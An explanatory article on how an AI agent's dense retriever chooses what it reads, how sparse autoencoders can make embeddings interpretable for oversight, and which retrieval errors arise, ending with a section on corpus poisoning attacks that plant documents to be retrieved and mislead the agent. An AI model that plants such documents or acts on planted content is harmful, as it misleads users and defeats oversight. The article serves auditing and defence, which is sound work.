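# Interpreting retrieval embeddings to oversee what AI agents read

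## How an agent's retriever chooses what the agent reads

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a file reader, reads the result, and then takes its next step. Many agents get part of what they read from a *retriever*, a system that picks a handful of texts from a collection (the *corpus*) that may hold millions. Many retrievers pick texts by comparing *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists.

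This works well but is hard to oversee. An overseer can read the query and the retrieved documents, but the retriever chose those documents through arithmetic on numbers that mean nothing to a person. Researchers have started to use a small neural network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each embedding as a short list of features that a person can describe, such as "kidney stones" or "quality of life". If the features are accurate, an overseer could use them to explain a retrieval, change it, or catch a document that an attacker has planted in the corpus.

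### One request from start to finish

*AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent working on a question from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark whose questions each take twenty or more searches. The agent had to identify an artist who won a certain award, whose country joined the European Union in 1995, and who produced a famous piece in the backroom of a small studio in the early 2010s, in a subgenre known for its euphoric finales. Earlier searches had identified the award as a Grammy. On its eighth turn, the agent wrote reasoning that named progressive house as the likely subgenre, then sent its search tool the query "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric".

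An *encoder*, the network that computes embeddings, turned the query into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The *index*, which holds the embedding of every document in the corpus, returned the n documents whose embeddings were nearest to the query's. On BrowseComp-Plus, n is 5, and the search tool cuts each document off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model received these five snippets as additional input and wrote its next step, which could be another search or a final answer. The agents in these tests averaged between 24 and 42 searches per question, depending on the model and the retriever.

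*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) is the practice of placing retrieved documents in a language model's input. That model is called the *generator*, and in an agent it is the model that acts.

The retriever did badly on this query. None of the five words mentions music, and a conventional embedding model matched them to video game studios. Chen and colleagues trained an encoder that reads the agent's reasoning along with the query, which supplies the missing context. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to the company's hosted search service, describes an option that rewrites a query into terser wording before the search. In both cases the encoder receives text that differs from the agent's query, so an audit that starts from that query will explain a vector the search didn't use.

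The choice of retriever can greatly affect what evidence an agent finds and how often it answers correctly. Chen and colleagues tested three retrievers with the same agent model, the open-weight Tongyi-DeepResearch. The agent answered 34% of the questions correctly with keyword search, 49% with a standard four-billion-parameter embedding model, and 66% with their own retriever, built from that embedding model. The share of the needed evidence that the agent retrieved at some point during the run also rose, from 47% to 60% to 79%.

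### Encoders, similarity and the index

Ranking documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's is called *dense retrieval*. The standard design goes back to *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, in which Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained two copies of BERT, an earlier language model. One embedded questions and the other embedded passages, each as a vector of 768 numbers. They trained on questions paired with passages that answer them, raising each question's similarity to the right passage relative to its similarity to wrong ones. The wrong passages were those that belonged to other questions in the same batch, plus one that shared many words with the question but lacked the answer. Later systems often use a single encoder for both questions and passages.

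Similarity here usually means either the dot product or cosine similarity. The *dot product* multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so (1, 2) and (3, 1) give 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. *Cosine similarity* divides the dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. For the same two vectors, it is 5 / (√5 × √10) ≈ 0.71. If every vector has length one, the two measures are equal.

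OpenAI gives an example in which embeddings rank the relevant sentence first and word matching does not. For the query "When did we go to the moon?", a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 gets a cosine similarity of 0.65 and a sentence about eating a moon cake gets 0.28. Scoring by shared words reverses the order, with 0% for the lunar landing and 40% for the cake.

The encoder processes the query and the document separately. Karpukhin and colleagues note that networks that compare the two texts directly are more expressive, but they don't allow document representations to be computed in advance. With separate encoding, every document's embedding exists before any query arrives, so an auditor can examine the whole index without waiting for a suspicious query.

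The retrieval system first splits long files into smaller pieces, a step called *chunking*. Karpukhin and colleagues split the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each. OpenAI's default is 800 tokens per chunk, with 400 tokens shared between neighbours, so most sentences in a long file appear in two chunks. Each chunk gets its own embedding. Below, "document" means whatever unit the index stores.

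An exact search compares the query with every stored vector. Large systems usually run an *approximate* nearest-neighbour search instead, which is much faster but occasionally misses a close match. Either kind of search returns only a small number of results. OpenAI's current service returns at most 10 by default, and the file-search tool in its older Assistants product returns up to 20.

### Keyword search and reranking

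Dense retrieval has an older rival that is still in wide use. *BM25* scores a document by the words it shares with the query. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, set out the formula, here with a for the parameter that they write as k₁:

$$\text{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{IDF}(t)\;\frac{f(t,D)\,(a+1)}{f(t,D)+a\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words t of the query Q, and f(t, D) is the number of times t occurs in document D. The IDF factor measures how rare a word is. To compute it, the formula adds 0.5 to both the number of documents without the word and the number with it, divides the first by the second, and takes the logarithm. In a corpus of a million documents, a word that occurs in ten of them has a weight of about 11.5, and a word that occurs in 400,000 has a weight of about 0.4. The fraction makes each further occurrence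 of a word add less to the score. With a = 0.9, the value that Karpukhin and colleagues used, ten occurrences in a document of average length count for only 1.74 times as much as one. The parameter b controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long documents.

BM25 scores a document by adding up a contribution from each query word, so a person can see how much each word counted towards the result. But it can miss a relevant passage that uses different words from the query. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the passage with the answer calls the character a "villain". On real Google queries, their dense retriever put a passage with the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On the SQuAD dataset, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to the dense retriever's 63.2%. SQuAD's annotators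 wrote each question after seeing the passage, so they tended to reuse its words.

The gap can be far larger in BM25's favour. On LIMIT, a benchmark built to expose the limits of giving each text a single vector, Clavié and colleagues report that the strongest single-vector models find under 10% of the relevant documents in their top 20, while BM25 finds over 95%. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the number of dimensions that the best achievable embeddings need grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size, which suggests that these models fail more because of what their encoders learn than because their vectors are too small.

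Many products run both methods and merge the results, and OpenAI lets developers set the weight of each. A *reranker* may then reorder the shortlist. It is usually a cross-encoder, which reads the query and one document together and scores the pair. *Efficient Neural Ranking using Forward Indexes and Lightweight Encoders* (2023) explains that this lets the network relate words in the query to words in the document, which two separate encoders cannot do. A cross-encoder is too slow to run on a whole corpus. Chen and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter language model rerank the top 20 documents, which raised the agent's accuracy from 49% to 56%. In such a system, the embeddings determine which documents reach the shortlist but have little effect on their final order.

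Text also reaches agents by routes other than embeddings. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists rule files that load before the agent's loop starts and files the agent opens itself. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a coding agent, Claude Code, that finds files by name and text matching.

### How researchers score a retriever

Researchers compare retrievers on test collections in which people have marked the relevant documents for each query. The common scores run from 0 to 1, and papers often give them as percentages.

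| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| recall@n | The share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the first n results | 3 of 4 relevant documents in the top 20: recall@20 = 0.75 |
| MRR@10 | 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or 0 if the top ten has none, averaged over queries | First relevant documents at rank 1 for one query and rank 4 for another: (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625 |
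| NDCG@10 | Credit for each relevant document in the top ten, smaller at lower ranks, divided by the credit for the best possible order | Two relevant documents, at ranks 1 and 3: 1.5 / 1.63 = 0.92 |

*LaPraDoR* (2022) defines NDCG@10 for relevant-or-not judgments by giving a relevant document at rank i a credit of 1/log₂(i + 1), which is 1 at rank one, 0.63 at rank two and 0.5 at rank three. *BEIR* (2021), a widely used suite of retrieval datasets, uses NDCG@10 for all its datasets because the metric handles both yes-or-no and graded judgments. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) points out that if a query has ten relevant documents, no retriever can score above 0.5 on recall@5.

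These scores are all averages over many queries, so a retriever with an excellent NDCG@10 can still return a bizarre result for a particular query, and the score won't help explain why.

### Why nobody can read an embedding directly

There are two separate reasons to doubt that each of the 768 numbers stands for something, as number 212 would if it were high for medical texts.

Rotating a whole set of vectors about the origin changes their coordinates but not the angles between them, so cosine similarity stays exactly the same, as *Word Embeddings* (2020) shows. Because retrieval training rewards similarities, it does little to align any one coordinate with any one meaning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with two meanings stored along two perpendicular directions. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate responds to both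 meanings, although no information has been lost. Finding the right rotation and undoing it would solve the problem.

No rotation removes *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Here, a *feature* is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog", that the network represents as a direction. At most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so a third must overlap with them. Shi and colleagues work through the case of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If a text has the first feature at strength 1 and neither of the others, measuring its vector along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. The two negative values are interference. Setting negative values to zero gives 1, 0, 0, which is correct. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features if only one appears at a time. If all three appear at equal strength,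 they cancel out, and the vector is identical to that of a text with none of them.

So the trick relies on sparsity, meaning that each input has few of the possible features. Text seems to be sparse in this way. A passage touches on a few subjects out of the many thousands in a large corpus, and encoders typically have at most 4,096 dimensions to represent them all. The unavoidable overlap can also be slight. Shi and colleagues review a bound showing that 32,768 directions in 1,024 dimensions must include a pair with a cosine of at least about 0.03, and two directions with that cosine are nearly perpendicular. Real features may overlap much more than this minimum.

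The first evidence for superposition came from very small networks that Elhage and colleagues (2022) built for the purpose in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They warned that it was very unclear what would generalise to real models. Researchers choose the features in a toy model, but nobody knows the features of a trained encoder, so every method has to estimate them. There is, however, direct evidence that single coordinates of some embeddings matter little. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that one large embedding model lost only about 1.5 points on retrieval tasks when the researchers kept only 512 of its dimensions, roughly 14%. If most coordinates are dispensable, a topic probably isn't represented by any single one.

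### The sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is meant to recover the feature directions from examples. It rebuilds each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park and colleagues (2025) observed that earlier work had mostly used SAEs to interpret dense embeddings themselves and had paid little attention to explaining retrieval results.

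Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, a study of medical search at the health company Doctolib, write the two halves of the network as

$$z=\text{TopK}_k\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here x is the embedding of a query or a document. The encoder subtracts b_pre, an offset that starts at the centre of the training data, and multiplies by a matrix W_enc to get m numbers, one for each available feature. It adjusts these numbers by b_enc, then the TopK step keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. The result is z, the *sparse code*, and each nonzero entry is the *activation* of one feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by its activation, sums the results and adds b_pre back to get x̂, an approximation of the original embedding.

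Training adjusts the matrices and offsets until the squared distance between x and x̂ is small. Researchers differ on the settings and on what other training objectives to include. In the three-direction plane above, a perfect SAE would have m = 3 and k = 1. In a real SAE, m is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in the embedding, and k might be 64. TopK clears away interference, as setting negatives to zero did in the plane.

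The SAE yields numbered, unlabeled directions, so a person or, more often these days, a language model has to look at the texts that activate feature 206 and propose that it stands for kidney stones. The SAE also rebuilds x imperfectly. The difference between x and x̂ is the *reconstruction error*, and if a document ranked highly because of something in that difference, no feature will show it.

### Three questions to keep apart

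If the features turn out to be readable, an overseer may ask why the retriever returned a document, whether anyone can change what it returns, and whether the document affected what the agent did. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Bouchacourt and Brison use feature activations to explain why one passage ranked above another. For a query about the impact of kidney stones on quality of life, the top-ranked passage had an activation of 0.514 on the "quality of life" feature and 0.486 on "kidney stones". An irrelevant passage in sixth place, from a pilot study of patients who had or had not received treatment for kidney stones, had activations of 0.317 and 0.340 on the same features. These activations explain the ranking clearly because the system in the example ranks passages by their sparse codes. If a retriever ranks by the original embeddings instead, the same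 features give only a hypothesis about its ranking, which still needs testing.

A good explanation of a feature also does not guarantee control over what the retriever returns. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by the evidence behind them, and they rank evidence that a feature is readable far below evidence that intervening on it changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. A feature can be described very well in words even if the network does not use it. Controlling the results also does not explain why a document was originally retrieved. If an overseer alters some features and the document drops out of the results, those features can affect its retrieval, but something else may have caused it to appear.

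Knowing that an agent retrieved a document doesn't show whether the document affected its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues set coding agents nine tasks, each with one specific rule to follow, and delivered the same rules in eight ways, with four runs of each combination. In one task, the agents failed every run, however the rules were delivered, although the instructions ranked the relevant rule as the highest priority. In another, the agent complied in all four runs of a set-up that had never shown it the rules. The numbers are small, and the rule files reached the agents without any embedding search, but both outcomes are just as possible with a retrieved document. It can be in the model's input and change nothing, or it can match what the agent did by coincidence. Distinguishing these cases from real influence takes an experiment on the agent, such as running the task again without the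 document.

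## Retrieval errors that occur without an attacker

A dense retriever can return the wrong documents even when nobody has tampered with the corpus. An auditor has to understand these errors before looking for planted documents, because whatever makes a useless page rank highly can do the same for an attacker's page. A sparse autoencoder might reveal errors that leave evidence in the embedding, but no analysis of the embedding can recover a relevant fact that the encoder never recorded.

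### Short, early, literal and repetitive text

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, began with 60 failed searches and split each similarity score into contributions from individual words. A long document played a part in 33 of the failures, a missing answer in 19, a mismatch between two forms of a name in 11, repetition in 6 and the position of the answer in 2. Some failures involved more than one of these problems.

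They then built controlled tests from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators have marked facts such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). A template turns each fact into a question, here "Where was Albert Einstein educated?" They chose questions for which exactly one sentence in the article, the *evidence sentence*, names both the subject and the answer. For each suspected bias, they made 250 pairs of documents in which both documents contain the answer but differ in one respect, and compared the scores that six dense retrievers gave them.

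| Bias | Document with the higher score | Document with the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | The evidence sentence alone | The evidence sentence followed by other text from the article |
| Position | Evidence sentence first | Evidence sentence last |
| Literal matching | Uses the same short name as the query | Uses a longer form of the name |
| Repetition | Evidence plus two sentences that name the subject again | Evidence plus two sentences that don't |

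The measure is a paired t-statistic, which divides the average difference in score by its standard error. With 250 pairs, a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. For literal matching, it was about 14 for Contriever (the version trained on MS MARCO, a large set of web searches) and 17 for Dragon+. A value of 17 means the average gap is slightly larger than one standard deviation of the gaps, so the bias is very consistent. The statistic doesn't measure how many ranks a document would lose in a real corpus.

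A fifth test replaced the evidence sentence with another sentence about the same subject that lacks the answer. The two Dragon models were best at giving the higher score to the document with the answer. Contriever without supervised training gave it the lower score. The presence of the answer often affected scores less than length, position or the form of a name did.

Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that unrelated text dilutes the evidence when the encoder compresses a document into one vector. Contriever averages the vectors of all the tokens, so the effect can be calculated in an idealised case. Suppose a document has nine sentences, each contributing a vector of length one, and eight of those vectors are perpendicular to that of the evidence sentence. The cosine between the document and the evidence sentence falls from 1, its value if the document contained only that sentence, to 1/√9 ≈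 0.33 if the other eight vectors are also perpendicular to each other. It falls to 1/√65 ≈ 0.12 if those eight all point the same way because the sentences share a subject.

Dilution should therefore leave the feature for the answer active but weak. But an SAE keeps only the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a document on many subjects may lose that feature. An auditor who doesn't see it then can't tell from the sparse code whether the document lacks the answer or contains it among a lot of other material.

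Position bias is easier to check. The auditor can move the sentence to the top of the document, compute the embedding again and see whether the sentence's features get stronger. Coelho and colleagues (2024) found that this bias arises during pretraining on pairs of related texts and gets worse with training on MS MARCO. Literal matching might appear as separate features for two names of the same person, or as one feature that responds much more strongly to one of the names.

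### When the biases combine

The most dramatic result comes from a test in which several biases all favor a document that lacks the answer. For the question "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", this document, which Fayyaz and colleagues call the *foil*, repeats the game's title twice and adds that the game received mixed reviews. The other document correctly states that Ubisoft published the game, but puts this between two copies of an unrelated passage about a town in Nigeria.

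The six dense retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of the 250 pairs. ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for each token, did so in 7.6%, and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever built on a language model, did so in 8.0%. This failure doesn't show up on ordinary benchmarks. Dragon+, which got 1.2% here, has a respectable recall@10 of 0.74 on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries.

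These percentages aren't error rates for a normal corpus, because few real pages consist of a title repeated three times or surround their only useful sentence with text about a different place. But pages that name a product often and say little about it are common enough, and a chunk boundary can easily leave an answer surrounded by text on another topic.

Fayyaz and colleagues also gave the documents to a generator. With the evidence document, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o mini 88.0%. With the foil, accuracy fell slightly below what the models achieved with no document, partly because they sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information. When the researchers deliberately added a false answer to the foil, performance dropped 34% compared with giving no document. An outdated page could do the same damage. An agent can search again when a page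 has no answer, but it has no reason to when the page confidently gives a wrong one.

Readable features should expose this kind of error quite well. The foil would have strong features for the game but none for publishers, so a person could see that it matched on the name alone.

None of these tests compares human-written with machine-written text, so they can't show whether retrievers score one above the other. A fair test would need pairs of passages that state the same facts and differ only in who wrote them. A language model's rewrite of a passage may be shorter, put the main point earlier or repeat names more often, and any of these could raise its score by itself.

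### The limit that dimension sets

Some errors would remain even if training removed every bias, because a fixed number of dimensions limits which sets of documents a query can return. For example, if four documents lie on a two-dimensional circle, at north, east, south and west, the two nearest to any other point on the circle are always neighbours. No query on the circle can therefore return north and south together, or east and west, which rules out two of the six possible pairs. Moving the documents around the circle doesn't help, since the top two will still be neighbours. In three dimensions, all six pairs can be returned if the documents are at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, because a query that points at the middle of any edge returns the two documents at its ends.

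Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general bound. Take a corpus of N documents and require that every set of n documents be the top n for some query, with each of them scoring at least 2γ above every document outside the set. All vectors have length one. The queries for two different sets must then be at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points with that spacing fit on a sphere in d dimensions, so

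$$\binom{N}{n}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}.$$

The left side is the number of possible sets. With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard for real models, embeddings of a million documents need at least 52 dimensions for n = 10, 425 for n = 100 and 3,296 for n = 1,000. The last figure is not far below the 4,096 dimensions of the largest common encoders. For an agent that reads five documents per search, the minimum is only 27, so the bound by itself does not limit such an agent.

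Weller and colleagues argue that the number of dimensions needed is much higher than the bound. They optimised the vectors directly, without using any text, solely to make every pair of documents retrievable. For 100 documents the bound is 4 dimensions, but the optimised vectors needed more than 18. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 768 dimensions are enough to retrieve every pair from about 1.7 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions from about 250 million.

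Other theorists dispute how much this matters. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, prove that if any margin in score will do, however small, the number of dimensions needed is proportional to n and doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. (Their k is the n used here.) However, *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* analyses a construction with 2n + 1 dimensions whose guaranteed margin, for pairs from 50,000 documents, is about 7 × 10⁻²¹, far too small to survive rounding. It also shows that the largest possible margin requires a number of dimensions proportional to n log(N/n), which is still modest for small n, and that a different training objective succeeds in far fewer dimensions. The optimiser's difficulties were therefore partly due to the objective that Weller and colleagues chose.

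These reassuring results depend on each query having few relevant documents. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal et al., 2026) constructs queries and documents for which a single vector per text would need exponentially many dimensions to rank all the relevant documents first. Using several vectors per text requires far fewer dimensions. On the paper's benchmark, ANDOR, single-vector models did poorly, and training improved them only marginally.

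Geometry can also hide a single document. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes documents that cannot be the nearest neighbour of any query. This can happen when a system ranks by dot product and lets vectors differ in length. If a document's vector lies inside the region spanned by the others, one of them always scores higher. If every vector has length one, a query vector identical to the document's would retrieve it, but the query encoder might never produce that vector. An auditor can check the index for hidden documents without seeing any queries.

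### LIMIT and the argument over its cause

To test the theory on real encoders, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, the benchmark on which BM25 far outscores single-vector models. Its corpus has 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like, and its 1,000 queries are simple questions such as "Who likes Quokkas?" Each query has two correct profiles. All the correct profiles come from a group of 46, which form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

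*Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Promptriever retrieved 19% of the correct profiles in its top 100 results, GritLM 16%, and Gemini Embeddings about 10%. ModernColBERT, which uses one vector per token, retrieved 65%, and BM25 nearly 90%. Even when Weller and colleagues cut the corpus to the 46 relevant profiles, the best embedding model put fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given all 46 profiles at once.

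BM25 succeeds because the query and the profile use the same word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and the Qwen3 embedding model's fell by 38.9%.

The failure is real, but it is poor evidence for the dimension limit. Weller and colleagues' optimiser fitted the 46-profile version in 12 dimensions. In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out that 5 dimensions are enough in principle. They attribute the failure to the unfamiliar format, since few documents in ordinary training data are long lists of unrelated items.

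Evidence conflicts on whether training fixes the problem. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar queries about other items, and the share of correct profiles in its top ten rose from near zero to at most 2.8%. S and colleagues split LIMIT itself at random into training and test queries and saw a rise from about 1% to about 40%. The second test may have been easier, because the model had trained on queries about the same small group of profiles. That training also reduced the model's recall@100 on MS MARCO by more than 40%.

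Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) offer the most useful diagnosis for an auditor in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They froze the document vectors and searched directly for query vectors that would rank the right documents first. On nearly all of 20 datasets, the vectors they found retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, while trained query encoders rarely passed 50% and often stayed below 25%. On LIMIT, a four-billion-parameter model learned its training queries perfectly but found 6.8% of the correct profiles for new queries, although it had seen all those profiles in training. A multi-vector model found 99.8%.

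Wikum and colleagues conclude that the query encoder is usually the bottleneck. They also construct a task in which a small, perfect query encoder exists, but any method that learns only from aggregate statistics of the training data would need exponentially many steps to beat chance. Under certain conditions, ordinary gradient-based training is such a method. Whether real retrieval tasks resemble this task is unknown.

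Random vectors would also pass this test, so passing it does not show that the document vectors contain the right information in a readable form. In several hundred dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the sum of any two is closer to both of them than to anything else in the corpus. A query vector that retrieves the right pair may therefore pick out those two points without corresponding to a liking for quokkas.

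A profile lists about 48 items. If the items had perpendicular vectors of equal length, the profile's embedding would have a cosine of only 1/√48 ≈ 0.14 with each. An auditor should compare the sparse codes of the query and the correct profile to see whether the item's feature is missing from one of them, or present in both but too weak to affect the rank. The auditor may be able to find the feature, since Clavié and colleagues improved LIMIT scores substantially with sparse features, but they took those features from the token vectors, before the encoder merges them into one.

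All these near misses become more frequent as the corpus grows. When S and colleagues added a million MS MARCO passages to SciFact, a small collection of scientific papers, recall@10 fell by roughly 20% for single-vector models. Their explanation is that similarity is a noisy estimate of relevance, so adding irrelevant documents makes it more likely that one will score highly by luck. The right document's embedding doesn't change, so the auditor has to look at the documents that now rank above it.

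### Negation and exclusion

Suppose an agent searches for migraine treatments other than triptans, a common class of migraine drugs. The query vector would ideally point towards migraine and away from triptans, but an encoder that mainly captures subject matter will put it near texts about triptans because the query mentions them. BM25 has the same problem because the word "triptans" adds to the score of every document that contains it.

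A similar problem arises when two documents differ only in a "not". *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026) addresses such reversals without retraining the encoder. It uses 300 sets of example sentences from one field to train a small projection, which reduces the 1,024-number embeddings of a standard model, E5-Large-v2, to a few dozen numbers. When trained and tested on legal text, the projection removed all the misleading near-matches from the top ten results.

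The projection's only input is the finished embedding, so reversing a sentence must change the embedding in a way that ordinary similarity gives too little weight. It is unclear how general this change is, because a script generated the examples and the projection may have learned the script's particular edits. The projection is expected to have more trouble with long narratives or reasoning that runs over several paragraphs.

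An SAE could easily miss a reversal that moves the embedding only slightly, because leaving it out adds little to the squared distance that training reduces. The difference may then end up in the reconstruction error. Many SAEs also have activations that are never negative, so they can't represent an exclusion by giving triptans a negative value. They would need a separate feature for "other than triptans".

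### Rare names

A retriever can also perform poorly on particular people, places and organisations. Sciavolino and colleagues (2021), cited by Fayyaz and colleagues, found that dense retrievers favour common entities. Variant spellings can also cause errors. In one failure that Fayyaz and colleagues examined, "esteban gomez" in one text did not match "estevao gomes" in the other.

*With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots, which are entities they miss. Small classifiers, known as *probes*, can predict these blind spots for a given retriever. An auditor could therefore list doubtful names in advance and send queries about them to keyword search as well.

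However, predicting a blind spot is easier than explaining one. An encoder might represent a little-known chemist only as "a chemist". A probe could learn that search tends to miss texts with such vague embeddings, and the SAE would show an accurate chemistry feature, but neither would recover which chemist the text was about. The sparse code would look normal even though it lacked the detail the query needed.

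### How wording affects newer retrievers

Most of the models in the bias experiments are small by current standards. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested six retrievers built on large language models, along with two older-style encoders, Contriever and BGE-M3. They altered queries in five ways and measured the percentage drop in NDCG@10.

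| Change to the query | Effect on MS MARCO | Effect on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One misspelled word | Contriever about 42%; BGE-M3 about 17%; general-purpose LLM retrievers 6–12% | Smaller differences between models on Natural Questions |
| One word replaced by a synonym | 22–27% for all models | Generally harmful |
| Whole query paraphrased | 13–20% | About 3% on HotpotQA |
| Common words such as "the" removed | 3–10% | BGE-M3 about 20% on Natural Questions |
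| Two words swapped | Smaller differences between models than on Natural Questions | On Natural Questions, about 3% for Contriever and more for several LLM retrievers |

Newer general-purpose models handle typing errors much better than older ones, but they are still about as sensitive to synonyms. Sensitivity to synonyms matters more for agents, because a language model seldom misspells a word but can phrase the same request in many ways. Query length probably matters too, since changing one word alters more of a short query than a long one. MS MARCO queries average six words and HotpotQA queries almost eighteen, and an agent's terse searches are closer to those in MS MARCO.

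The synonym figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the automatic replacement could make a query ungrammatical. It turned "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", so a drop after that edit is partly due to the broken grammar.

Training for harder, reasoning-based searches doesn't make models less sensitive to wording. Misspellings lowered the scores of two of the three reasoning-oriented models by about 27% on MS MARCO. One of them, ReasonEmbed, had the best score on 9 of the 12 datasets in BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, but scored 48.5 on finding duplicate questions, where BM25 scored 76.9. BM25 still beat every dense model on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments.

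An auditor can check for sensitivity to wording by embedding a query and a rewording of it, then seeing which features change. Li and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require rewording queries. Models whose embeddings have a high average cosine similarity to one another tend to be more vulnerable to surface changes in wording. But training a model to spread its embeddings out did not consistently make it more robust, so the measure is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

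### Facts that the embedding never held

Some information never reaches the vector, and the simplest cause is truncation. Li and colleagues cut documents at 512 tokens for Contriever and 8,192 for the other dense models. Documents in BrowseComp-Plus average 5,179 words, so Contriever processes at most about a tenth of a typical one. If the answer comes after the cutoff, deleting it would not change the embedding. An SAE therefore can't reveal this error, but a log of how much of each document the encoder processed would.

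The encoder can also process a detail but lose it when it merges the text into one vector. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) warns that a high similarity score may reflect general relatedness but not a detail in a small part of the document. A date, a dosage or an exception at the end of a contract could be lost this way, while the remaining features still describe the subject correctly.

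One way to estimate how much of a text its embedding preserves is to try to rebuild the text from the embedding. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) did this for several commercial and open models. On reworded instructions, text rebuilt from GTR-base's 768-number embeddings scored 24.4 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original wording. Text rebuilt from mistral-embed's 1,024-number embeddings scored 13.8, so a longer embedding doesn't guarantee that more of the text can be recovered. An embedding may still contain information that is missing from a poor reconstruction, because the program that rebuilds the text may suit one model better than another.

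An auditor can test for a particular fact more directly by writing two versions of the document that differ only in that fact and embedding both. If the embeddings are identical, their sparse codes will be too, so no SAE can distinguish the versions. If the embeddings differ but the codes don't, the SAE has lost the fact, and a larger or better one might recover it. If the codes differ, the auditor can examine the features that changed, though a single pair can't show whether those features track the fact or just the words that changed.

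## Documents planted to be retrieved

An attacker can cause retrieval errors by *corpus poisoning*, which means adding documents to a corpus so that the retriever returns them and they mislead the model that reads them. The attack leaves the encoder and the generator unchanged, so it needs no access to their training and takes effect as soon as the system indexes the new documents.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) splits the attacker's problem into two conditions. The *retrieval condition* is that the planted document is among the n documents the retriever returns. The *generation condition* is that the document, once in the generator's input, leads it to give the attacker's answer. With an agent, the attacker's goal can be an action instead of an answer.

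A planted document, however persuasive, can change an answer only if a search returns it. Retrieval alone is not enough, since a string of nonsense might rank first for thousands of queries without changing any answers. Papers use "attack success rate" for both retrieval and changed answers, so a figure of 90% may count retrieved documents in one paper and changed answers in another.

### What attackers can write to and what they know

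For most of these attacks, the attacker must be able to add documents, but doesn't need to read the rest of the corpus, alter the models or see users' queries. Zou and colleagues suggest that if the corpus is collected from the web, an attacker could edit Wikipedia, post fake news or host a website. They cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. If the corpus is a company's private files, the attacker could be an insider.

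A *white-box* attacker has a copy of the encoder and can calculate how each change of wording moves a document's embedding. A *black-box* attacker has no copy. The white-box assumption is often realistic because many products use public encoders. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) note in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that one public encoder, MiniLM, had over 300 million downloads by February 2025.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the queries. Some know the exact question they want to affect, some know only its topic, such as a public figure, and some know almost nothing and try to reach every query. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider the topic-level attack the most realistic, since people who manipulate search engines usually want to reach a particular audience. They find that attacks get harder as the targeted queries become more diverse.

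### A few passages for thousands of queries

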